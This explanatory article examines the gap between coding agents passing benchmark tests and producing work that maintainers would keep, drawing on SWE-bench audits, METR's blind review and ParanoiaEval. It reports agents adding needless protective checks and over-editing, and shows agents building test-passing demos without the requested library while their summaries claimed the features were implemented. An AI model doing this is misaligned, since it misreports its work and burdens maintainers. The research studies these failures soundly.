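# Measuring whether AI agent output was wanted, not just completed

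## What task-success metrics record, and what they miss

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Researchers mostly judge agents by task success, the share of tasks whose output passes a fixed check. For agents that write software, the check is usually automated tests, which run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Task success does not measure whether the output was wanted, meaning that its recipient would choose to keep it, knowing what it contains and what keeping it would require. Most of the evidence on the difference between successful and wanted output comes from software, because programmers' tools record what happens to each piece of work after delivery.

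In an invented case, a user of an open-source web framework reports that a date field crashes when someone types in a very large year. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter the project, gives the report to an agent. The agent fixes the faulty line, and every test passes. But it also adds a validation module and several configuration settings, and rewrites two neighbouring functions. The change comes to about 400 lines, where the maintainer would have changed five. Keeping it would mean reading all 400 lines now and maintaining them for years, so the maintainer rejects it and writes the five lines by hand. The task still counts as a success because the agent stopped the crash and the tests passed.

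Four hundred lines is an extreme figure. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined successful patches (sets of code changes) from 18 current models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the same problem. Most of the surplus was tests (61 percent) and documentation (13 percent), which a maintainer may welcome. But on average, 11 percent of the separate blocks of code in an agent's patch were unneeded, meaning the tests still passed when the researchers removed any one of them. Of the unneeded blocks that they probed further, 89 percent changed how the program behaves, so a reviewer can't safely skip them.

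### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Many published success figures for coding agents come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the larger set behind it from about 90,000 GitHub pull requests, which are code changes proposed for review, in 12 popular Python projects. They kept pull requests that maintainers had merged into the project's code, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They also required at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers then screened 1,699 of these tasks, with three people reviewing each, and OpenAI drew the 500 from those that nobody had marked as seriously flawed.

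An agent attempting a task receives a repository, meaning the project's full code as it stood before the human fix, and the text of the issue. It sees neither the tests nor the human fix. When it has finished editing, the grader applies its patch to a clean copy of the repository, adds the tests from the original pull request, and runs two sets:

- The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must now pass. They stand for the reported problem.
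- The pass-to-pass tests passed before and must go on passing. They guard what already worked. The median task in the original benchmark had 51 of them.

A single failure in either set fails the attempt. A partial fix therefore scores the same as no valid patch at all, a point that *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) makes explicit. The headline figure, the resolve rate, is simply

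resolve rate = tasks whose patch passes every test ÷ tasks attempted.

In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96 percent of the original tasks. Goel and colleagues ran 18 models on the Verified set, and each resolved between 64.0 and 89.4 percent of the tasks.

A pass shows that the patched program gives the required result on every input the tests try, and that the tested parts of the old program still work. This is useful because code that fails a fair test is rarely worth keeping. However, the program may still behave incorrectly on other inputs. The grade also doesn't depend on the patch's length, or on whether the agent used the project's own helper functions or wrote new ones. The 400 lines in the invented case don't lower the agent's score unless they break a test. Tests the agent writes don't affect its score either, because the grader resets the test files before running them.

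Maintainers care about qualities that functional tests don't check. In *Stay away from my trash*, a maintainer of the drawing library tldraw describes AI-written pull requests that solved a problem but ignored the existing patterns in the code. Each task in the benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes a sample repair that passes the functional test but violates a stated engineering requirement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

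The choice of tasks further limits what a pass means. Every task comes from a change that maintainers accepted, so the benchmark contains no request that a project would have refused outright. The tasks are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that experienced engineers could finish around 90 percent of them in under an hour, and that the human fixes for the quickest group of tasks change five lines on average.

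### Errors in both directions

Tests can pass work that is wrong. In one benchmark task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original tests use only a password that is already text, so 25 agent patches passed without the conversion. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) found this case while writing stronger tests for about half of the benchmark's tasks. They then reran 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184, nearly one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent.

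Other methods give higher figures, but they count differences from the human fix, not errors. Wang, Pradel and Liu, in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), generated tests on which 29.6 percent of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, had two language models compare passing patches with the human ones, and both models reported a functional difference in 57 percent. A patch may differ because the issue left a choice open, so neither figure is a rate of wrong patches, but both show how much behaviour the tests leave unchecked.

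Tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in another 18.8 percent they checked for functions that were not in the task description. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human developer chose and the issue does not contain. An agent that solves the problem without using that name fails at the import, before the tests check what its code does.

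The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500 if all the others are sound. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, covered the whole set by using two language models to check whether every reasonable fix would pass, and 23 percent of tasks were flagged by both. They then had a model loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61 percent passed. Some of that gain comes merely from easier tests, since applying the same loosening to tasks that neither model had flagged let 29 percent of their failed patches pass too. The 61 percent is therefore an upper bound on the share of these patches that were good work rejected by strict tests. In the METR study, maintainers reviewed a small batch of failed patches and found valid ones on only 1 of 27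 issues. How often the tests reject good work remains uncertain.

An agent can also pass an unfair test by remembering the answer, because the benchmark uses public projects that were in models' training data. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the model recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the tests required but the issue didn't mention. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the successor's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests cover too little.

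Both errors arise because developers write the tests for a pull request with one fix in mind. The tests may require details specific to that fix and fail to check for mistakes it doesn't contain. According to *Probe to Generate* (2026), benchmark builders generally reuse these tests unchanged.

Researchers can't count on the two errors to cancel out. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by 14.56 percentage points on average. Crediting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add a median of 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points, to the scores of leading submissions. Even if the totals matched, the corrections would apply to different patches, so a score could be about right overall while the tests mislabeled many individual patches. This matters to anyone comparing test results with what maintainers kept.

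### From request to revert

Nobody uses a patch that an agent writes for a benchmark. In a working project, the tests are one check among several. A person, the requester, describes a task to the agent. The agent edits files, and the requester keeps the edits, discards them or asks for changes. Kept edits go into a commit, a set of changes saved in the project's history with an author and a date. One or more commits make up a pull request. Reviewers comment on it, the project's tests usually run again, and someone may revise the code. A maintainer then merges the pull request or closes it unmerged. After a merge, other people may rewrite some of the lines or revert the change by adding a later change that undoes it.

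The requester and the maintainer may be the same person. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl software describes an agent that could open pull requests but was not permitted to merge them. The maintainer reviewed each one and sent back or rejected those that looked wrong. When the requester and maintainer are strangers, the maintainer may refuse a change the requester wants, so researchers have to state whose wishes they are measuring.

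| Stage | What happens | Signal | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The requester describes the task | None yet | Chat or issue text |
| Edits | The agent changes files; the requester responds | Acceptance, discard, pushback | Logs of the editor or agent |
| Commit | The requester saves the edits worth keeping | Discard, for edits that never get this far | Project history, set against the logs |
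| Pull request and review | Reviewers comment and ask for changes | Review comments, rejection | Code-hosting site |
| Merge | A maintainer accepts the change | Merge | Code-hosting site and project history |
| Later modification | People rewrite or delete lines | Code survival | Project history |
| Revert | Someone undoes the change | Revert | Project history |
| Continued use | The requester lives with the result | Regret | Nowhere, unless someone asks |

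Pushback here means a message that corrects or rejects what the agent has just done. Code survival is the share of agent-written lines still present, or still unmodified, at a stated later point. Regret is the user's later judgement that they would rather not have received, kept or acted on the output.

Each signal covers only the work that passed the stages before it. Suppose a requester throws away 70 of an agent's 100 attempts and submits the other 30, and a maintainer merges 27 of those. The merge rate is 90 percent, but only 27 percent of the attempts were merged. A code-survival figure would cover only those 27.

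### Proxies, construct validity and human baselines

All of these signals are proxies, which are easily recorded quantities that stand in for ones that are harder to record. A merge, for example, stands in for the maintainer's wish to have the change. Wang and colleagues argue that research on coding agents relies on a poor proxy by using benchmark difficulty to stand in for practical value.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and it depends on what the measure is used for. A resolve rate has fair construct validity as a measure of whether agents can repair small, well-described bugs, but much less as a measure of whether maintainers want the repairs.

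A human baseline is the same measure taken on human work in the same setting. METR gave its reviewers some of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, without saying who wrote them. The reviewers accepted 68 percent. If they accept 34 percent of an agent's patches, the agent has reached half the human rate. Without the baseline, a reader would compare that 34 percent with 100 percent.

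Goel and colleagues put the developers' own patches through the same procedure and found about 14 percent of the code unneeded, slightly more than the agents' 11 percent. But when they also compared the program's behaviour with and without each block, the agents came out 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers.

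## Defining unwanted output before counting it

Before collecting data, researchers have to decide whose judgement counts, when that person judges the output, and what alternative they compare it with. These choices can change whether the same piece of work counts as wanted.

### Whose judgement, when, and against what

Joel Reymont wanted to debug OCaml programs on a Mac, but the compiler did not produce the information a debugger needs. Over several days, Reymont steered two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, until they had added it. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a thread on the OCaml forum, Reymont reports that all tests pass and that the work finally meets a long-standing need. A core maintainer still refused the 13,000-line pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the maintainer cited copyright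 concerns, a lack of reviewers, and a poor fit with the project's practices. Another contributor wrote in the thread that the change looked largely like a copy of work in OxCaml, a variant of OCaml, and that people were already preparing to bring that work into the main compiler.

So the requester wanted the output and the maintainer did not. It was a clear gain over having no debugger, but it duplicated the OxCaml version and somebody would still have to review it. The date matters too, since Reymont could use the work at once but would need it less when the OxCaml version arrived.

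Requesters and maintainers disagree partly because they take on different burdens. A requester knows the need firsthand, while a reviewer has to read the code for hours and a maintainer has to look after it for years. In *Maintenance bottlenecks in the compiler distribution*, OCaml's maintainers say that more people have wanted to submit changes than to review them since the project moved to GitHub in 2014. When reviewers are that scarce, a maintainer may refuse code that works.

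A request doesn't prove that the work was wanted either. In an experiment described in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), users repeatedly asked agents to refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does). Across the 60 codebases, all five models kept editing after no further change was needed, without improving the code. They often reversed their own decisions to stop when the user asked again.

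Someone who judges output on sight doesn't yet know whether it holds up in use. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that developers who had accepted a code completion generally either left it nearly intact or deleted it entirely. A study that stopped at acceptance would count the deleted completions as wanted. A later judgment can account for maintenance work and regret, but by then the project may have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

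Whether output is unwanted depends just as much on what it is compared with. In the invented case of the crashing date field, the agent's 400-line fix may be better than no fix, but it is worse than a colleague's five-line fix. It is also worse than the maintainer writing those five lines alone, if reading the agent's version takes longer.

### Kinds of unwanted output

A working classification needs at least six kinds.

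- The wrong thing built well. One agent, asked for a reusable library of interface components, delivered a demonstration page in a single 1,758-line file and no library at all. It comes from an experiment by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*.
- More than was asked. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave GPT-5.4 a function with a one-line bug. The model deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly checks and conversions of the input. The one-line fix passes the same five tests.
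- Needless protective work. An agent adds a fallback for old versions of Python to a project that runs only on new ones.
- Duplicates of existing work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 agent pull requests that projects had not merged, of which 562 were still accessible. In 142 of them, maintainers pointed to another pull request that already made the change.
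- Right content in a form nobody can maintain. OCaml's maintainers had known for years how to add debugging information. According to a comment quoted in the forum thread, the difficulty was finding a way to do it at a maintenance burden they would accept.
- Work whose need has passed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human fix in advance, and gave agents the old bug report. The right response was to leave the working code alone, but agents changed it in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

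Counting only surplus work would favour an agent that does nothing. Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if it was gone. This instruction raised the share of cases in which the model correctly left fixed code alone from 60.5 to 88.5 percent. But when an earlier patch had only partly fixed the bug, it also raised the share in which the model wrongly left the code alone, from 77.3 to 93.6 percent.

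The size of a change alone doesn't show whether an agent did too much. Zhu and colleagues had people inspect 100 repairs that passed the tests but appeared to change far more code than necessary. Of the cases the inspectors could judge, 82.3 percent contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

The kinds also overlap. The OCaml pull request was arguably both a duplicate and too costly to maintain. Published studies also classify overlapping cases differently. Ehsani and colleagues count a change "superseded" by another pull request as a duplicate, but they list one that was "already superseded by more recent pushes" as an unwanted feature. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) treats superseded work as its own category, under fixes that are no longer relevant. Shares from the two studies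 are therefore not comparable. Researchers can avoid some of these inconsistencies by allowing several labels per item or by writing down which label takes priority.

Some rejected work belongs to none of the six kinds, because nobody judged it. Of the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues labelled, 228 were closed before anyone had engaged meaningfully with them. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected fixes. These items need an "unknown" label, since the lack of a recorded judgment doesn't show that they were unwanted. Other work is rejected because of how it was made. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) includes a few cases in which reviewers lacked confidence in code because an AI had written it without enough human review. They might have welcomed the same code from a person who could vouch for it.

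### A perfect score without the requested library

Ma and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether agents deliver what was requested or only the behaviour that tests check. They gave agents a working data table built in React and asked for an equivalent in Angular, another web interface framework. The written task required standalone, reusable components and ruled out "monolithic demos".

The researchers scored each result with 222 browser tests that compare its behaviour with the original's. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests run on a demonstration app that is supposed to use the library. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent did the task three times with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

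- Without the tests, the agent decided for itself how to check its work. The researchers later wrote a small app around each library in order to score it.
- With the tests and a warning, the agent could run them at any time. It saw each test's name and result but not its code, and its instructions called the tests a development aid, "not the goal".
- With the tests and no warning, the instructions told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

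The researchers then audited four parts of each result: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part they located the code in the library and checked whether the demonstration app called it. They classed a part as unused if the library implemented it but the app ran its own copy, and as missing if the library had no working implementation.

To confirm these verdicts, the researchers replaced the library's code for a part with an empty function and reran the relevant tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the tests had never run the library's resizing code. In a Claude run whose app did use the library, the same change cut the number of passing tests from 29 to 17. The tests still passed for all 12 unused parts, and some failed for each of the three used parts that the researchers checked.

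| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Parts unused or missing, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Tests and warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Tests and warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| Tests, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| Tests, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

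The agent that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access all scored 221 or 222, yet in seven of them at least one part of the library was unused or missing. Neither the scores nor the agents' closing messages showed which seven. The agent that built no library, for example, reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing.

Of the 20 failed parts, eight were missing. The other 12 existed and may work, but the near-perfect scores are no evidence that they do. The libraries built without the tests were real but lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours, so a requester might not have wanted those as they stood either. The experiment covered only one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this failure happens but not how common it is. The audit was possible because the task stated what kind of thing to deliver as well as how it should behave.

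### Protective work that the facts rule out

Needless protection is harder to define, because the same backup or extra check can be prudent in one project and pointless in another. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two versions of each task that differ in a single fact. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old expression with a newer Python function. The project supports only Python releases that have the function, so a fallback for older releases is unnecessary. The second version of the task adds a note in the code saying that another tool, built for an older Python, copies this file, which makes the fallback reasonable.

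An action counts as unnecessary if the task can be completed without it, if it guards against some risk, and if it goes beyond what the known facts call for. The facts can settle a risk in four ways:

- The failure cannot happen.
- Someone or something else already handles it, such as a server that runs every test on each pull request.
- The user has set how much checking to do.
- The user has decided to accept the risk.

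The benchmark has 50 pairs of each type, based on 44 situations found in records of real coding sessions. The deciding fact is always a statement, such as "this is the final version", rather than an order not to add checks, so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record of each run and judges whether it contains the unnecessary work. The violation rate is the share of runs with the deciding fact present in which the agent did that work anyway. A second score measures how far the fact changes the agent's behaviour:

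evidence responsiveness = 1 − (rate with the fact present ÷ rate with it absent).

Claude Opus 5 did the protective work in 58.7 percent of runs with the fact present and 78.7 percent with it absent, so its responsiveness is 1 − 58.7/78.7, or about 25 percent. The full results cover 9,600 runs, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Tasks completed | Violation rate (fact present) | Same work, fact absent | Evidence responsiveness |
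|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8 | 58.7 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 62.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6 | 21.0 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5 | 18.2 | 42.7 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 45.2 | 43.5 |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest violation rate largely because it adds little protection whatever the facts, whereas Haiku 4.5 adds a lot but varies the amount most with the facts. Higher task completion was not associated with fewer violations, and 92.7 percent of the runs with a violation still passed the task's check. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, so differences between the two families may come from the surrounding software.

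The rate of excess work fell most when the user limited how much checking to do, from 78.5 percent without the limit to 26.4 percent with it. The fact that something else already handled the risk made almost no difference (21.8 against 20.9 percent). But the limits on checking appeared in the instructions, while facts about who handles a risk were mostly in the project's files, where an agent may have overlooked them.

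Luo and colleagues also asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 successful runs without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. The developers would have accepted the output unchanged in 38 percent of runs with unnecessary protection and 78 percent of runs without it. Unnecessary protection was therefore often unwanted, but not always, and some output without it was unwanted too. The developers saw the deciding fact in each record, which probably made unnecessary work easier to spot than in an ordinary review.

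### Subjectivity and agreement between raters

Whether output was wanted is partly a matter of taste, but researchers can measure how much people's judgments differ. They can write a labelling guide, have two people apply it separately to the same items, and report how well their labels agree.

The annotation guide has to specify who judges the output, when they judge it and what they compare it with, and then say how to handle borderline cases. In ParanoiaEval, for instance, annotators don't count one targeted test or a final look at the changes as a violation. They count any further action as a violation if it would become reasonable once the deciding fact was removed. They record wrong answers separately.

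Raw agreement can flatter the raters, because two people who call nearly everything wanted will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters label 100 patches:

| | B: wanted | B: unwanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wanted | 70 | 10 | 80 |
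| A: unwanted | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 patches wanted and agree on 80 patches, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would choose "wanted" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of patches and "unwanted" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had called only half the patches wanted and they still disagreed on 20, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, researchers should publish the table of counts with it.

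In Abujadallah and colleagues' study of rejected fixes, two raters disagreed on 93 of 306 pull requests. Their agreement was 70 percent, with a kappa of 0.605, which the researchers call substantial. A third person settled the disagreements.

A better labelling guide can raise agreement between raters. Ehsani and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of only 0.55 on their first 50 pull requests. They discussed the disagreements, refined the categories and labelled 50 more, after which kappa over all 100 was 0.91. Some of that rise may come from discussing the first 50, which are included in the final figure. The raters then split the remaining 500 between them, so most of the study's pull requests had only one rater each.

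Judgements about code can be consistent even without such training. Zhu and colleagues showed three developers pairs of working repairs and asked which was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69 for the first question and 0.85 for the second. Kappa can also measure how well an automated judge agrees with human labels. The judge in ParanoiaEval reached 0.93 against labels that two experts had agreed on for 200 runs.

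High agreement shows only that raters apply a guide consistently. The guide may still fail to capture what the recipient wants. Two OCaml maintainers could agree perfectly that Reymont's pull request was unwanted while Reymont used the code every day. If one rater speaks for the requester and the other for the project, a low kappa may mean that the two want different things, and averaging their labels would hide this. The study should then report separate rates of unwanted output for the requester and the project.

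## Asking maintainers and clients whether they would take the work

The most direct way to find out whether work was wanted is to show it to someone who would have to keep it and ask them to accept or refuse it, with a reason. The researcher hides where the work came from, because reviewers may judge it differently if they know an AI produced it. The reviewers also judge some human work, which provides a baseline.

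This method produces a verdict on every item, including work a requester would normally have discarded before a maintainer saw it. But it takes a lot of expert time, so studies tend to be small.

### A blind review of 296 agent pull requests

In March 2026, METR applied the method to SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which builds documentation), and one on pytest (which runs tests). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers earned an hourly wage, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

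The agent patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, along with 47 human patches the projects had merged years before. Most of the agent patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected without asking the maintainers, except for a small batch it used to check this assumption.

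The researchers first deleted leftover debugging files from the agents' patches. They then uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state when the issue was open. Reviews came in waves, and no wave contained two patches for the same issue. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they would in real life, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old code, so the maintainers had to rely on being told that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, named the main problem, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent.

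The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, but on average they rated all the human patches as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85 percent of them as at least 80 percent of the way. METR concludes that whether a nearly mergeable patch is accepted depends partly on taste. To allow for this, it divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 33 percent and narrows the gap to 24.2 points.

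Even when METR counted every patch rated more than 80 percent of the way to mergeable as accepted, the models' scores were about half their test scores, so the result does not depend on maintainers rejecting patches over minor problems.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied a lot. The table below gives standard errors in brackets to show sampling uncertainty, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The last column shows how much faster test scores rose than acceptance rates did from older to newer models.

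| Patches included | Gap after adjustment, in points | Extra yearly rise in test scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |

The last column is much weaker evidence than the first. If test scores rise faster than acceptance rates, benchmarks overstate how fast agents are improving as well as how capable they are now. However, the overall estimate of that difference, 9.6 points a year, is less than two standard errors from zero. It shrinks to 4.1 when GPT-5 is left out, and it is negative for scikit-learn. METR calls the finding only suggestive.

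Maintainers refused patches mainly because they did not fix the reported problem, broke other code, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches worked and fell short only on quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models. Asking maintainers for their reasons is useful because the acceptance rate alone would have hidden the progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

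METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. An agent told to use the project's existing helper function might have fixed its patch within minutes. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, because these are in the projects' history. That would raise the human baseline and make the agents' adjusted scores too low.

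Other conditions favoured the agents, which did not have to write tests and had their work tidied by the researchers. The lack of automatic checks could have pushed the results either way, since the maintainers had to find errors by reading but also had fewer warnings to object to. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody had to maintain the code afterwards.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Current models pass many more of the benchmark's tests, so the 24-point gap should not be subtracted from their scores. ParanoiaEval provides some newer evidence from developers who rated agents' work, but they did not maintain the projects, and that study had no human baseline.

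METR also expressed the gap in task length, by estimating how long a task would take a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks. The difference may still help explain METR's earlier finding that AI tools slowed open-source developers down.

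### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

If maintainers accept 34 percent of an agent's patches and 68 percent of human ones, the adjusted rate is 50 percent, which means they accepted the agent's patches half as often as human ones. It does not show that half of the agent's patches were good enough to merge.

That conclusion follows only if the maintainers never accept a bad patch. They refused 32 percent of the human patches, so their decisions are clearly noisy, and noisy reviewers probably let some bad patches through as well. Say they accept 10 percent of the bad ones, and let w be the share of the agent's patches that are good. The patches they accept are then 68 percent of the good ones plus 10 percent of the rest:

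0.34 = 0.68w + 0.10(1 − w)

0.24 = 0.58w

w ≈ 0.41

So the same reviews imply that 41 percent of the patches were good, rather than 50 percent. The general formula is

w = (a − f) ÷ (s − f),

where a is the acceptance rate for the agent's patches, s the rate for good patches and f the rate for bad ones. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

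The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every patch is either good or bad. In practice, many are nearly good enough.
- All the human patches were good. If one in ten was bad, s would be about 74 percent and w would fall to 37 percent.
- Maintainers treat a good agent patch exactly as they treat a good human one. If they can recognise an agent's style and dislike it, w comes out too low.
- Maintainers accept bad patches equally often whichever agent wrote them. A newer model may write bad code that looks more convincing, in which case its score would be too high.

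The 10 percent is invented for the example. A study could measure the real figure by mixing in patches with a known defect and counting how many the maintainers accept.

In METR's study, the correction would apply only to patches that passed the tests, since the rest were rejected automatically. Maintainers accepted roughly 39 percent of the passing patches. Simple division gives an estimate of 58 percent for the share of good patches, and an f of 10 percent lowers it to 51 percent. The difference is modest here, but it grows as acceptance rates fall, because mistaken acceptances then make up a larger share of all acceptances.

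The 68 percent baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent. An acceptance rate of 34 percent could therefore be adjusted to anything between 42 and 62 percent, even before counting the uncertainty in the 34 percent itself. METR notes that its error bars leave out the baseline's uncertainty. A similar study would benefit from reviewing more human patches, since every adjusted score depends on them.

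### FrontierCode and written standards

A study like METR's has to bring its maintainers back each time a new model comes out. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to avoid this with a benchmark named FrontierCode. Maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change, and a grading program then applies those requirements to any agent's patch.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so an agent has to use the project itself to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

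Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to agree to merge it. Others, such as readability, affect the score without ruling out a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

The grading program checks these criteria in several ways:

- **Behaviour.** It runs tests on the patched code. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. This avoids unfair failures like the one on the pylint task.
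- **Scope.** It checks which files the patch changes and how many lines it adds. For some tasks, a language model also checks that the change stays in the right place, such as inside a single function. A limit on size would have stopped the 400-line fix for the crashing date field.
- **The agent's own tests.** It runs them on the original, unfixed code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Failing is not proof of a good test, however, since a test can also fail on old code merely because it calls a function that does not exist yet.
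- **Code quality.** A language model compares the patch with written instructions from the maintainer.

These criteria cover more than whether code works. In one task, a C++ project needed a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so functional tests would not have found the problem. But if a developer later redirected warnings, only the first line of each would go to the new destination, so the rubric treats this as a blocker.

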